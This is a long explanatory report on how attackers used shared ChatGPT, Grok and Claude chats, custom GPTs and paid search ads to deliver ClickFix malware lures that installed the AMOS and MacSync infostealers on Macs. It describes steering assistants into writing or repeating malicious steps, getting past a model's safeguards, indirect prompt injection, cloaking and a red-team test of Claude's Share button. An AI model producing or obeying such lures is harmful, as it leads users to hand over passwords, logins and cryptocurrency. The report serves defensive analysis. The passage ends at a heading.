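# When attackers use an AI assistant's credibility to pass on harmful instructions

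## How an AI platform's name comes to stand behind an attacker's words

Laundered trust is the credibility that an attacker's harmful instructions gain by appearing under a reputable platform's name. Criminals first got it from file-sharing and code-hosting services. Since late 2025, security companies have also reported it on AI platforms, mostly OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The attacker either gets the assistant to write the instructions or puts them on a page of the AI company's website. People who follow them usually install malware that steals their passwords.

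In a composite of the reported cases, the owner of a nearly full Mac searches Google for a way to clear space. One of the top results is a chatgpt.com page showing a conversation in which somebody asked the same question and ChatGPT answered with numbered steps and an assurance that they leave personal data alone. One step is to paste a line of text into Terminal, the Mac's application for typed commands. The owner pastes it, and a request for the Mac's password appears. This seems reasonable for system maintenance, so the owner types it in. The pasted line then uses the password to install a program that gathers saved logins and sends them to the attacker.

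Most of these details come from a December 2025 infection described in *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the security company Huntress' account of its own investigation. The page was a genuine ChatGPT conversation that the attacker had held and then made public. The attacker had not broken into OpenAI or forged its website.

### What users can publish on an AI company's website

A shared chat is a saved copy of a conversation with an assistant, published at a link on the provider's own domain. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, anyone with the link can open a chat shared from a personal account, the creator's name is hidden by default, and the link has no expiry date. A user can also share a single response without the rest of the conversation, so the reader does not see the request that produced it. Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* describes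 a similar feature for Claude, a snapshot that anyone with the link can read without an account.

An artifact is a page or small application that Claude generates and that its user can publish at a public link. It can look like almost any web page, including a download page. According to Anthropic's *Share artifacts*, visitors must currently sign in to Claude to open one, except for legacy artifacts published from a chat, which anyone can open. Anthropic says that outsiders who open a public artifact see the label "Content is user-generated and unverified". It also advises people to treat someone else's artifact like a file from an unknown sender. The advice is sound, but it is on a help page that someone arriving from a search result has no particular reason to have read.

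A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user configures and names, and that others can open on ChatGPT's website. The security company Doppel found public custom GPTs that posed as assistants for an airline and for a well-known cryptocurrency company. Unlike a shared chat, which is fixed text, a custom GPT replies to visitors, and its builder's instructions shape every reply. Visitors who use a public link cannot view those instructions, according to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*. Personal accounts can no longer create custom GPTs, and OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date.

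### From the page to the stolen password

ClickFix is a deception in which an attacker tells the victim to copy a command and run it on their own computer. Microsoft (2025) first saw it between March and June 2024, in emails with an attachment that opened a fake Word error message. Clicking a button marked "How to fix" silently copied malicious code to the clipboard and displayed instructions for pasting it into a command window. By August 2025, Microsoft was reporting that such campaigns targeted thousands of devices every day.

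The trick works because the victim performs the last step by hand. MITRE's *User Execution* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, notes that this can get an attack past email filters and browser protections, which are meant to stop malicious files. On Macs, Apple's Gatekeeper checks downloaded applications but not commands that a user pastes into Terminal, so the victim in the Huntress case saw no warning.

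Security companies define ClickFix differently. Huntress wrote that its December case was not ClickFix, a name it associated with fake "prove you're human" prompts. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) described a very similar case, a shared chat posing as an installation guide for OpenAI's Atlas browser, and called it a variation of ClickFix. Microsoft (2026) defines the technique on Macs as persuading users to run a command in Terminal instead of downloading an application, and both cases fit that definition. The broader usage is more sensible because the command does the same damage whatever the pretext for pasting it.

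The command usually installs an infostealer, which is malware that collects passwords, login cookies, files and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to the attacker. Login cookies keep a person signed in to a website, so a thief who has them may not need the password. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) also lists credit card details and the information that browsers store for filling in forms. In December 2025, the Centre (2025) reported that infostealers had hit thousands of Australians in recent months. That count includes all infostealers and does not separate out those that came through an AI platform.

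None of this works unless people find the page. Malvertising means buying advertisements, often in search results, that lead to malicious pages. According to MITRE's *Acquire Infrastructure*, users may struggle to tell these advertisements from ordinary results. In the Atlas case, the attackers bought Google ads, and the first sponsored link in a search for "chatgpt atlas" could be one that visibly led to chatgpt.com. Attackers can also raise a page in the unpaid results by manipulating the signals that search engines use for ranking, which security companies call SEO poisoning.

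Maharaj (2026), in *LLMShare*, estimated that victims reach ClickFix attacks through search results rather than email in four cases out of five. The estimate uses data from Push Security, the browser security company where Maharaj works. Most numbers in this field also come from companies that have a product to sell and see attacks on their own customers, who may not resemble the public.

### Two ways to steer an assistant

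Steering means causing an assistant to produce the words an attacker wants. An attacker can do this by prompting the assistant in their own conversation or by planting text that the assistant reads in someone else's.

On the publishing route, the attacker uses their own account to prompt the assistant until it produces a convincing guide containing the malicious command. The attacker then publishes the guide and buys or manipulates a place for it in the search results. Kaspersky reports that in the Atlas case the attackers also cleaned up the earlier part of the conversation to avoid arousing suspicion. The investigations firm Kroll dealt with another case, in which the lure was a fix for an audio problem. ChatGPT had generated the instructions, but only because the attacker had bypassed its safeguards.

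Victims on this route read an answer that somebody else extracted from the assistant to deceive them. They never ask the assistant anything themselves, so they miss the warning it would probably have given them. When Kaspersky asked ChatGPT whether to follow the instructions in the fake Atlas guide, it answered that doing so was not safe.

On the planted-text route, the victim holds the account and asks the question. While looking something up, the assistant reads an email, web page or post that an attacker has prepared. If that text contains instructions and the assistant obeys them, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. In a simpler version, the text contains false claims rather than instructions, and the assistant repeats them as its own recommendation. Maharaj mentions a campaign of roughly this kind, in which attackers combined SEO poisoning with manipulated chatbot recommendations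 to spread malware that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's graphics card.

Each route leaves different evidence. A shared chat is a published page with an address, an account behind it and the same text for every reader, so a researcher can report it and the provider can delete it. A steered answer exists inside one person's private conversation. The attacker may have no account with the provider, and the planted text usually sits on a website that the provider does not control. But the provider's model writes the answer when the victim asks, so the provider has a chance to catch the bad advice before anyone reads it. With a shared chat, that chance comes earlier, when the attacker presses "Share".

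### People recognise the brand, filters score the domain

A page of this kind has to get past two audiences, which judge it by different signs. People judge it by its brand and appearance. Huntress listed several kinds of trust at work in its December case, including trust in the search engine, the platform, the familiar format of a ChatGPT answer, and the everyday habit of copying commands from forums. This is the investigators' interpretation of what a victim did. They did not test how many more readers would refuse the same steps on an unknown website.

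The interpretation is still plausible, because the usual advice fails here. OpenAI tells people to confirm that a shared link uses the chatgpt.com domain and comes from a trusted sender. The attacker's page is on that domain, and someone who clicked on a search result has no sender to assess.

The one clue in the Atlas case was a notice above the chat identifying it as a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT and "anonymous". Kaspersky thought a careful user would see at once what it was, which may be right, but a less careful user could just as easily take the notice as confirmation that ChatGPT wrote the guide, which in a sense it did. The notice gave only part of the guide's provenance, meaning information about where it came from. It identified the model that wrote the guide, but not who asked for it or what text they supplied.

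Automated filters rely on domain reputation, the trust score that browsers, filters and people attach to a web address because of who owns it. Maharaj explains that security tools rate chatgpt.com and claude.ai as safe. This is correct as a judgement of the two companies, but it doesn't reflect who wrote a particular page. An employer can't easily block the domain either, because staff would also lose access to the assistant.

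Once the victim leaves the trusted domain, attackers may also show automated visitors a different page from the one people see, which is called cloaking. Maharaj found that one fake ChatGPT notice led to a site that showed people a copy of OpenAI's download page but showed a scanning service the homepage of a virtual-reality company. Microsoft saw cloaking in a Mac ClickFix campaign in 2026.

A remedy that works for people may not work for filters, and vice versa. A warning label on the page might stop a person, but it won't affect a filter that scores only the domain. Moving users' pages to a separate domain would let filters score them separately from the platform's own pages, but many people would never notice the change.

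### The parties, and what is in dispute

The attacker, who writes the lure and pays to promote it, is the obvious culprit. But neither Huntress nor Kaspersky names an attacker, so anyone who wants compensation or wants to prevent more attacks has to look at the other parties.

The AI provider runs the model and, on the publishing route, hosts the page and decides who may publish. Anthropic does not let members of its Team and Enterprise plans create public links to chats, and OpenAI limits links from business workspaces to members of the same workspace. Both companies could therefore keep shared chats away from strangers, but they have chosen to leave those from personal accounts open. They have good reasons for this, since people share chats to show colleagues and friends something useful.

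The search engine determines which page a person sees first. When the link is an advertisement, the company that sells it also takes the attacker's money.

The operating-system maker controls the last barrier before the command runs. MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) reports that Apple added one in March 2026 with macOS 26.4, which can block a paste into Terminal and warn of possible malware. According to Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*, the alert is for people who do not regularly use Terminal and who copied the command from a source such as a website or a chat agent. They can still click "Paste Anyway", unless macOS recognises the command as known malware. Warnings can also shift the attack elsewhere. Microsoft suspects that ClickFix operators moved to the Windows Run box, a small field for launching programs, partly because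 Windows Terminal warned users who pasted several lines at once.

The user also plays a part, by pasting the command and typing the password. But the Mac owner in the composite example had an ordinary problem and had reached the address that security advice recommends looking for, so it seems unfair to call this careless.

One of the three questions these cases raise about the parties is who is responsible for the harm, and in particular how much responsibility the provider bears. Much of the legal answer depends on the hosting exemption, a rule that protects a service from liability for content its users post, usually on certain conditions. Legislators wrote such rules for text that users write themselves, and it is not obvious how the rules apply when the company's model wrote the text at an attacker's request.

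Kaspersky points to malicious documents in Dropbox, phishing in Google Docs and malware in GitHub comments as forerunners of the shared-chat attack. The companies behind those services have had longer than AI platforms to find out which countermeasures work.

The remaining question is which controls would reduce the harm. Candidates include better provenance and tighter sharing controls, meaning any limits a provider puts on publishing, finding, advertising or displaying content made with its assistant. Each burdens the many people who share chats and artifacts honestly. To be justified, it would have to keep a fair number of people like the Mac owner from reaching the page, or from pasting the line once they had.

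## Shared ChatGPT and Grok chats that installed malware, December 2025

On 5 December 2025, Huntress received an alert for the infostealer Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS) on a customer's Mac. Its analysts found a Google search for "Clear disk space on macOS", followed by a visit to chatgpt.com. They had expected to trace the infection to a phishing email or a doctored installer.

Two links near the top of the search results led to shared chats, one from ChatGPT and one from Grok, xAI's assistant. Both had titles about clearing storage on a Mac and were on the companies' real websites. The customer opened the ChatGPT one, which had numbered steps, emoji and a neatly formatted block of code, along with phrases such as "safely removes" and "does not modify system settings". The customer saw nothing alarming and ran the command as written.

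Huntress then tried other everyday searches, such as how to free up storage on a Mac, and got similar results. It concluded that the attackers were deliberately targeting common troubleshooting questions. The Grok chat gave the same instructions as the ChatGPT one, apart from a slightly different download address hidden in the command. So a safeguard at OpenAI alone would have left the Grok chat in place.

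The Eclectic Light Company, a website about Macs that had no part in the investigation, got the same result. *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025) describes how the site's writer repeated the search, opened the ChatGPT link and followed the steps on a virtual Mac, a simulated computer that is safe to infect. The command, which came with a one-click copy button and an explanation of what it supposedly did, installed AMOS.

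It is less clear how the attackers got the command into the chats. Kaspersky attributes the fake Atlas guide it described to prompt engineering, meaning carefully worded requests. Jonathan Semon, who co-wrote the Huntress report, suggested in IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* that the attacker might instead have used the platform's display features to pull in text from an outside page, so that it looked like the assistant's own answer.

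Kroll tried to recreate the chat from its audio case. It asked ChatGPT for the original prompt, entered the prompt it got back, and received a safety message instead of the malicious steps. This is weak evidence about the safeguards, because the prompt ChatGPT supplied may not be what the attacker typed. Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* says Huntress reproduced the attack on ChatGPT and Grok, but Huntress' own report describes finding malicious chats already published on both.

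Whether the model wrote the malicious steps affects the provider's responsibility. If it did, its safety training failed. If the chat page only displayed text from elsewhere, the weakness is closer to that of any website that publishes user uploads.

### What the command did, and why macOS let it run

The pasted line fetched a script that prompted for a "System Password" and silently checked it. If the password was correct, the script gained full administrative control of the Mac and installed AMOS in a hidden file. According to Huntress, AMOS takes what infostealers usually take and also targets Keychain, Apple's built-in password store. The malware also looked for two cryptocurrency wallet programs, Ledger Wallet and Trezor Suite, and replaced them with fakes that prompted for the owner's seed phrase, the list of words that gives access to the money. AMOS restarted within a second if it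 was shut down, and again after every reboot. In the Atlas case, Kaspersky also found a backdoor that let the attacker control the computer remotely.

Gatekeeper did not check the pasted command because it regulates application launches, and a pasted command does not launch an application, as Patrick Wardle explains in *ClickFix* (2026). If the victim had downloaded and opened a program from outside the App Store, Gatekeeper would have checked that it came from an identified developer and that Apple had screened it for known malware, according to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*.

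The download method also helped the malware avoid Gatekeeper, which relies on a quarantine mark that macOS normally puts on newly downloaded files. The command-line tool that fetched AMOS doesn't add this mark. The attackers' script tried to remove it anyway, which Huntress thought odd.

Apple also says that macOS checks all software for known malicious content the first time it opens, however it reached the computer. But the check can only catch malware that Apple already recognises, and Huntress reported no security warning at any stage.

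An experienced user could have spotted the fake password request. According to the Eclectic Light Company, a genuine request in Terminal reads "Password:", shows a small key symbol and hides what the user types. The fake one read "System Password:" and displayed every character. Someone using Terminal for the first time would have had nothing to compare it with.

Wardle showed in February 2026 that software could interrupt a paste. A new feature in BlockBlock, a Mac security tool, pauses Terminal when the user presses the keyboard shortcut for pasting, shows the copied text and asks for confirmation. It misses pastes made through the right-click menu and also interrupts harmless ones. Wardle had first looked at Apple's system for outside security tools and found no way to intercept a paste with it. Apple was therefore better placed than anyone else to add this barrier, and it did so in March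 2026.

### Paid advertisements or manipulated rankings

The fake Atlas guide that Kaspersky reported used the same method on people who wanted a new browser. The advertisement's title was "ChatGPT™ Atlas for macOS – Download ChatGPT Atlas for Mac", roughly what they would have expected to see. The installation instructions were a single line to paste, and the script then prompted victims for their password until they typed it correctly. In a press release, Kaspersky analyst Vladimir Gursky said that a trusted domain and a simple instruction were enough to make many users drop their usual caution (Kaspersky, 2025). Kaspersky did not publish a number of victims.

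Kaspersky and Huntress differ on how the chats reached the top of Google. Kaspersky describes paid advertisements. Huntress wrote that the attackers had manipulated the search rankings and that the chats surfaced "organically", meaning without payment. But its report also places both links above the organic results, where Google often puts advertisements.

The other evidence points to advertisements, at least for the ChatGPT link. Semon told IT Brew that the Huntress customer had clicked a sponsored result. The Eclectic Light Company repeated the search and found the ChatGPT link at the top of Google's sponsored results. Google said it had suspended the accounts behind the campaigns for breaking its advertising policies, which implies that someone had bought ads. Kroll also traced its audio case to a Google ad.

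By December 2025, it would have been harder to get a shared ChatGPT chat to rank in unpaid search results. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's sharing feature has privacy risks* notes that Google briefly indexed public ChatGPT links before OpenAI withdrew the feature that allowed this in August 2025. OpenAI now says that shared pages are not intended for search-engine indexing. Such pages can still appear in search results, though. MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search* reports that, according to Anthropic, some Claude chats appeared on Google and Bing because users had posted the links elsewhere online.

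The Grok link is less certain, since the main evidence that it was an advertisement is its position on the page. Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) allows for both advertising and search manipulation. Huntress' *How a Google Search for Claude Led to MacSync*, an account of a later attack through a shared Claude chat, still uses the broad phrase "poisoned search results" for the 2025 case. Most likely, the attackers paid for the ChatGPT result, and probably for the Grok one too, and Huntress used the language of search manipulation loosely.

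This affects who could have stopped the attack. OpenAI intends to keep shared chats out of the search index, but that does nothing against an advertisement, because the advertiser supplies the link. An advertiser also needs a Google account and has to pay, so Google dealt directly with the attacker and had a chance to check where the link led. Readers could also have checked who placed the ad. Malwarebytes explains that the menu beside a Google ad shows the advertiser's verified name and location, though few people look there before clicking on a link to a website they already know.

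### How Google, OpenAI and xAI responded

Semon said he had sent the findings and the links to all three companies. Google spokesperson Nate Funkhouser told IT Brew that distributing malware was "an egregious violation of our ads policies" and that Google had suspended the accounts linked to the campaigns.

Engadget found that the ChatGPT link stayed on Google for at least half a day after Huntress published its report on 9 December. The Eclectic Light Company saw the sponsored links disappear while it was preparing its article of 11 December. Google's statement, as IT Brew quotes it, includes no figures for accounts, clicks or how long the ads had been running, so it is impossible to say how many people the ads reached.

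By late January 2026, despite the suspensions, an almost identical lure was at the top of the sponsored results for a search about clearing a Mac's cache, as The Eclectic Light Company's *More malware from Google search* (2026) reports. This time the page was on Medium, where anyone can publish articles. An attacker whose account is suspended loses little if they can open another and publish the same text elsewhere.

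OpenAI did not respond to IT Brew's requests for comment and appears to have made no public statement about either the Huntress or the Kaspersky case. xAI replied to IT Brew only with "Legacy Media Lies". Neither Huntress nor IT Brew reports whether the companies deleted the chats or closed the accounts that created them. They may have done so without announcing it, but outsiders cannot judge how quickly they acted.

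OpenAI's public advice on the attack was also still inadequate in June 2026. Its *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* had one entry on how to tell whether a shared link is safe or really from OpenAI. The answer first gave the address that all such links share, including malicious ones, then recommended caution and a trusted source. The FAQ also described a "Report conversation" button, which is useful to someone who already suspects the page.

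Semon suggested a notice telling readers that they are viewing a shared conversation and should not run commands or download anything from it. That would have warned readers of the danger in both cases, whereas the notice above the Atlas guide only identified the page as a copy of somebody's chat.

### Which trust came from the AI provider

According to Huntress, the attack exploited readers' trust in the search engine, the platform, the format, the content and their own habits. AI providers were responsible for only some of this trust.

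The attacker could rely on people's trust in Google, OpenAI and xAI without having to imitate anything. People tend to take a place at the top of Google's results as an endorsement, even when somebody has paid for it. They trusted the platform because OpenAI's or xAI's name was in the link, and the format because the page looked exactly like the answers they read every day.

The steps seemed reasonable partly because people already knew that Terminal is a real tool for maintaining a Mac. The attacker chose the command, but if the provider's model wrote the calm explanation around it, the model also helped make the command believable.

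The habit of copying commands is older than chatbots. Huntress mentions Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as well as Apple's support forums and Reddit. It also mentions AI conversations, which is fair because AI providers now encourage the habit too, and assistants often have good reasons to give people commands to paste.

The attackers could also work without a shared chat on an AI provider's site. The Medium page is one example. *進化する悪意*, the Japanese edition of a March 2026 report by the security company Sophos, describes another. In November 2025, Sophos found a Google ad for the Atlas browser that led to a fake OpenAI page on Google Sites, a free website builder. The next month, it found Google ads leading to shared ChatGPT chats about cleaning up a Mac, which sent visitors to a fake GitHub page with the malicious command. Sophos does not know whether the same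 people ran both campaigns.

Sophos also came closest to measuring how many people were affected. It queried a page the attackers had built to count their victims, and found that people had clicked "Copy" on the fake installation pages thousands of times by 22 December. Not every click led to an infection, because some people will have stopped before pasting. The counter was on the pages that came after the chat, so it can't show how many visitors would have left if an unfamiliar website had sent them there.

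Sophos thinks attackers turned to shared chats partly because the public has heard years of warnings about malicious websites and few about this newer feature. That is plausible, but none of these companies compared how well the same lure works on an AI platform and on an ordinary website.

The provider's name probably mattered more in the Atlas case than in the disk-space one. Someone with a full disk might accept advice from any reputable source, so a Medium article could have worked nearly as well. But people who want OpenAI's browser have good reason to download it only from OpenAI's own website, and the advertisement took them there.

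## Shared Claude chats labelled "Apple Support", 2026

On 10 May 2026, Berk Albayrak, a security engineer at Trendyol Group, warned on LinkedIn about a Google ad that appeared in searches for a Mac version of Claude. The ad led to a shared chat on claude.ai with a command that was supposed to install Claude but instead installed an infostealer called MacSync. The news site BleepingComputer investigated the same day and found a second, similar chat, according to Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026).

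As in the Atlas case, people who wanted an AI company's product arrived at that company's real website. This time the page was also labelled "Shared by Apple Support".

### How one campaign moved from GitLab to claude.ai

*Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign*, by the Japanese security company Trend Micro, gives the most detailed record of these attacks. From 8 April to 14 June 2026, Trend Micro followed Google ads that led to ClickFix pages. Most of the pages imitated AI tools, including Claude Code (Anthropic's programming assistant), OpenAI's Codex and the search engine Perplexity. Others offered to clean up a Mac, as the lures of December 2025 had.

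Trend Micro thinks the attackers chose these products because programmers are used to typing commands. That makes sense, because installing many real programming tools also involves pasting a command, and this step would not have seemed odd to someone installing Claude Code.

Trend Micro counted 106 malicious hostnames (website addresses), 92 of them on GitLab Pages, a free service for hosting simple websites under the gitlab.io domain. On 6 May, the attackers began buying ads that led straight to shared chats on claude.ai. Trend Micro divides the campaign into six waves. The last column of the table shows its total for each wave divided by the number of days in that wave.

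| Wave | Dates in 2026 | Where the ads led | Recorded visits | Visits per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8–13 April | Mostly GitLab Pages | 753 | 126 |
| 2 | 14–21 April | Mostly GitLab Pages | 246 | 31 |
| 3 | 22–28 April | Mostly GitLab Pages | 652 | 93 |
| 4 | 29 April–5 May | Mostly GitLab Pages | 248 | 35 |
| 5 | 6–14 May | Almost entirely claude.ai, at least 45 shared chats | 294 | 33 |
| 6 | 21 May–14 June | Only claude.ai, at least 61 shared chats | 337 | 13 |

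The move to shared chats suggests that the attackers valued the claude.ai domain. They had used GitLab Pages for four weeks, switched almost completely within days, and were still using shared chats when the study ended more than five weeks later.

The attackers probably switched to make people less suspicious rather than to get past filters, because gitlab.io already had a good domain reputation. Someone looking for Claude might hesitate at a gitlab.io address, especially as some of the attackers' addresses misspelled "Claude", whereas the new links were on the domain that person would expect.

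But the move doesn't prove that the AI domain made the lure more effective. That would require comparing how many visitors pasted the command on each host, and Trend Micro has no such figures. Visits per day were lower on claude.ai than in most of the earlier waves, but the attackers may just have bought fewer ads. They may have left GitLab because it was deleting their pages, or because a shared chat takes less work than a website.

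There is also some doubt about whether the same people ran all six waves. Trend Micro infers a single operator because the same advertising campaigns promoted both the AI lures and the Mac-cleaning ones. This is reasonable evidence for the waves in which both themes appeared. The report contains no comparable evidence linking the GitLab pages to the later chats, and wave six used 33 new Google campaigns.

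Attackers didn't come to depend on claude.ai. *Fake Claude Code Installers Spread Through Google Ads* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) described Google ads and Bing redirects that led Mac users to fake Claude Code pages in October. The next month, the security company Cato Networks reported Google ads for Claude Code and Codex that led to fake installer pages, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026). That campaign also used cloaking, which isn't possible with a shared chat, so using a trusted domain also has a disadvantage for the attacker.

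### What "over 2,000 victims" means

Trend Micro's report opens with the claim that the campaign sent "over 2,000 victims" to malicious pages. The only figures in the report that match this are the visits in the six waves, which total 2,530. These visits are not confirmed infections. Some visitors will have closed the page or noticed that something was wrong, and one person may have visited several times.

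The real number of infected Macs could be well below 2,530. It could also be higher, because no single security company sees all the traffic to claude.ai or GitLab.

The geographical figures also need caution. Taiwan accounted for 772 visits, or 30.5% of the total, and the Asia-Pacific region for about two-thirds. Trend Micro concludes that the attackers aimed their ads at the region, but acknowledges that people there may have clicked more often. Trend Micro may also have more customers there and so see more of the visits.

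Trend Micro also exaggerates when it writes that the move to claude.ai left defenders with no automated control to fall back on. A filter could no longer block the page by its domain, but the pasted command still had to download malware from another address, and Malwarebytes reports in *Fake Claude search results lure Mac users into ClickFix attack* (2026) that its software was blocking one of those addresses. Up-to-date Macs could also show Apple's paste warning. Trend Micro itself recommends software that detects the malware on the victim's computer.

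### An attacker's chosen name in Anthropic's own notice

*ClaudeFix*, a report by the security company Zscaler, explains that the "Apple Support" label was probably the display name the attackers had set on their Claude account, which the shared page showed in the top right corner. Trend Micro also saw chats in which the attackers posed as a "Corda Team".

The name also appeared in the safety notice that Anthropic puts above shared chats to tell readers what they are looking at. Huntress' *Fake Claude Install Guide Leads to MacSync Stealer and RAT* describes a July case in which the notice read "This is a copy of a chat between Claude and Apple Support". This was accurate only in that an account with that name existed, and most readers would take the name to mean Apple.

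The notice above the fake Atlas guide in 2025 labelled the other party "anonymous", which was true but not very helpful. Anthropic's notice included more information about the chat's source, but it was more misleading because the attacker had supplied that extra information and nobody had checked it.

The label makes Anthropic more responsible for the deception than if it had only hosted the page. The attackers chose the name, but Anthropic designed the page to put it in a statement from the company, where a careful reader would look to find out who created the page.

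It is harder to say how much the label mattered. Huntress wrote in August that the name was meant to suggest that Apple and Anthropic were sharing the instructions jointly. This is the investigators' interpretation of the page, not something the victim reported. The label can't have drawn anyone to the chat, since people saw it only after clicking the ad. But it could have reassured someone unsure whether to paste the command, since a message from Apple about installing software on a Mac is plausible.

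Users may have been able to label shared chats with the names of companies other than Apple. In late July, Nolan (2026) reported in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* that one of the shared chats then appearing in Google results contained explicit material and was labelled "shared by Anthropic". Nolan doesn't say who created the chat, but if it was an ordinary user, Anthropic had not reserved its own name.

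Anthropic could have blocked display names that belong to well-known companies, but attackers would then have tried something vaguer, such as "Mac Help Desk". Leaving display names off public links would have been more reliable. Honest users would lose little, because they can tell friends and colleagues who the link is from.

### Moonlock's test of the Share button

Moonlock, which sells security software for Macs, tested how hard it was to make such a page. In May, it opened a Claude account with only an email address and no identity check, and named the account "Apple Support". It then asked Claude to reproduce the text of one of the malicious guides and pressed "Share".

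Claude reproduced the text but added a "Scam Warning" at the end that explained the danger of pasting commands into Terminal. The platform still created the public link.

A warning placed after the command would help some readers, but anyone who followed the steps in order would reach the command first. The attackers' own chats had no warning. According to Moonlock, the attackers appear to have got Claude to repeat their prepared text without assessing it.

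If Moonlock is right, the attackers wrote the malicious steps in these cases and Claude copied them out, whereas in the December 2025 cases it was uncertain whether the model had written them. Better training might have made Claude refuse, and the test suggests that it could recognise the scam. But an attacker can keep trying different requests in private until one works.

Anthropic's model had identified the text as a likely scam before Moonlock pressed "Share", but Moonlock could still make the chat public. A check on publication could have used that warning and also examined the command itself. Zscaler found that the commands in this campaign typically had the same form, with the download address scrambled to make it unreadable. Programmers often share chats full of commands, so blocking every command would be a nuisance, but far fewer of them have a reason to publish one that hides its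 download address.

Moonlock tested only one account and one guide, and the page describing the result also advertises a product that scans Terminal commands. The result is from May, before Anthropic's promised changes, and may no longer hold.

### The attacks continued into July

When Moonlock published its test on 15 May, five days after Albayrak's post, the malicious chats were still online but the ads appeared to have stopped. That fits Trend Micro's dates, which have wave five ending on 14 May and wave six starting on 21 May. Whatever stopped the first set of ads seems to have delayed the attackers by about a week.

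Zscaler then found more of these ads in its customers' web traffic records. From 12 to 19 June, it observed 22 ad campaign IDs, the numbers Google assigns to advertisers' campaigns. The ads all ran on Google and appeared under seven search terms, from "claude" to one that included the Chinese word for a desktop program. People who typed only "claude" may have been trying to open the chatbot rather than install anything.

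Trend Micro recorded shared Claude chats of this kind from 6 May onward, and Huntress investigated another case in mid-July. Zscaler calls the campaign short-lived, based only on what its own customers encountered.

A large number of campaign IDs probably means that the attackers could replace their ads easily. They may not have needed their own advertising accounts. According to ThreatRoundup, the ads that Cato Networks found in November ran under the names of real businesses unrelated to programming, including a nutrition company, and Cato suspects that attackers had hijacked those accounts. Google's advertiser identity checks can't do much about a stolen account, although a nutrition company advertising Claude Code ought to look suspicious. Nobody has shown that the attackers behind the shared chats used hijacked accounts.

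The attackers replaced their download addresses just as freely. Zscaler lists well over a hundred, many named after local American businesses such as carpet cleaners and dog trainers. Victims never saw these names because the command concealed them. The attackers could therefore lose any one address and carry on, while the part of the attack that victims saw stayed on claude.ai.

In the July case, a Huntress customer searched Google for how to install Claude Code on a Mac and clicked a sponsored result. The attackers certainly paid for this result, which was uncertain in the December case. The customer's browser history contained the redirect that Google uses to bill advertisers, which an unpaid result doesn't produce. Huntress found the same malware on a second Mac, where the pasted command used a different download address.

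MacSync resembles AMOS, the infostealer from the December cases, but it needs the victim to do more. Before stealing anything, it asks for Full Disk Access, a permission that lets a program read protected files. A program can't grant itself this permission on macOS, so the malware opens the right settings page and asks the victim to turn on the permission and restart Terminal. It then keeps asking for the Mac's password until the victim enters the right one, as in the Atlas case.

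Each request gave the customer another chance to stop. The customer eventually shut the Mac down when something looked wrong, but by then the malware had packed the stolen data into an archive and installed a program for controlling the computer remotely. Like AMOS, MacSync replaces certain cryptocurrency wallet apps with fakes that ask for the seed phrase. Huntress considers this the worst part, because people can't cancel a stolen seed phrase the way they can change a password.

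Zscaler and Huntress both found the same Russian-language programmer's note in the code, about a routine that often crashed when Firefox was running. The June and July attacks therefore used closely related versions of the same software. Different people may still have published the chats, since criminals often rent malware from its developers. The two versions reported in May also differed. The one BleepingComputer examined shut itself down on Macs with a Russian keyboard setting, while the one Albayrak reported didn't check for that setting.

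### What Anthropic did

After Trend Micro contacted Anthropic, the company investigated, banned the accounts responsible and disabled the malicious chats. Trend Micro wrote that Anthropic was also "implementing additional abuse mitigations" for shared chats. Zscaler notified Anthropic as well, and the chats it had reported were no longer accessible when it published its findings. Outsiders learned less about OpenAI's or xAI's response in December.

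Neither security company says when it contacted Anthropic or how long the chats then stayed up, so readers can't judge how quickly Anthropic responded. The July infection came about a month after the last visits in Trend Micro's study. Whatever Anthropic had changed by then did not stop that chat or remove the "Apple Support" label from it.

It is also unclear what the additional measures were. Anthropic's *Release notes* for Claude, which run to 12 November 2026, mention no new protections for shared chats and no change to display names. The August entries announce an automatic check for malicious content in skills and plugins (add-ons for Claude) that business customers upload. The lack of any mention of shared chats is not strong evidence that nothing changed, because companies often keep their abuse detection secret so that attackers can't work around it.

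Sharing a chat now defaults to inviting people by email, and only the invited address can open it, according to Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people* as it stood in early December 2026. This mainly helps people who might otherwise publish something private by accident. Attackers can still choose a public link, which Anthropic offers on its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans. Its help page on public links doesn't mention checking the sharer's name or looking for dangerous commands.

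That page does explain that every shared chat carries an instruction telling search engines not to list it. That instruction addresses the privacy problem that Nolan reported, but it does nothing against paid ads, and neither does OpenAI's similar policy.

Anthropic may have been able to detect those paid visits. Trend Micro found that the ads' links included Google's tracking codes, which a website normally receives with each page request. Trend Micro advised Anthropic to look for shared chats that contain Terminal commands and get their visitors from paid ads. This check should produce few false alarms, because people rarely buy ads for a chat they want to show a colleague.

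The problem with names could return in email invitations, which include the sharer's name and the chat's title. The help page doesn't mention a check on either. An attacker who could still use the name "Apple Support" might get Anthropic to email someone an invitation under that name. Anthropic limits how many people a user can invite in a day, which would make this hard to do on a large scale, and none of the security companies has reported such an attack.

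The fake installer pages of October and November might be a sign that claude.ai had become harder to abuse, but they might equally have been made by attackers who had never used it.

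## Fake pages and fake bots built inside ChatGPT and Claude

A shared chat always looks like a chat, which limits what an attacker can pass it off as. But ChatGPT and Claude also let users publish web pages, and ChatGPT lets them publish bots. In 2026, attackers used these features to imitate an installation guide, an outage notice, a download page and a new version of ChatGPT.

### A warning in January

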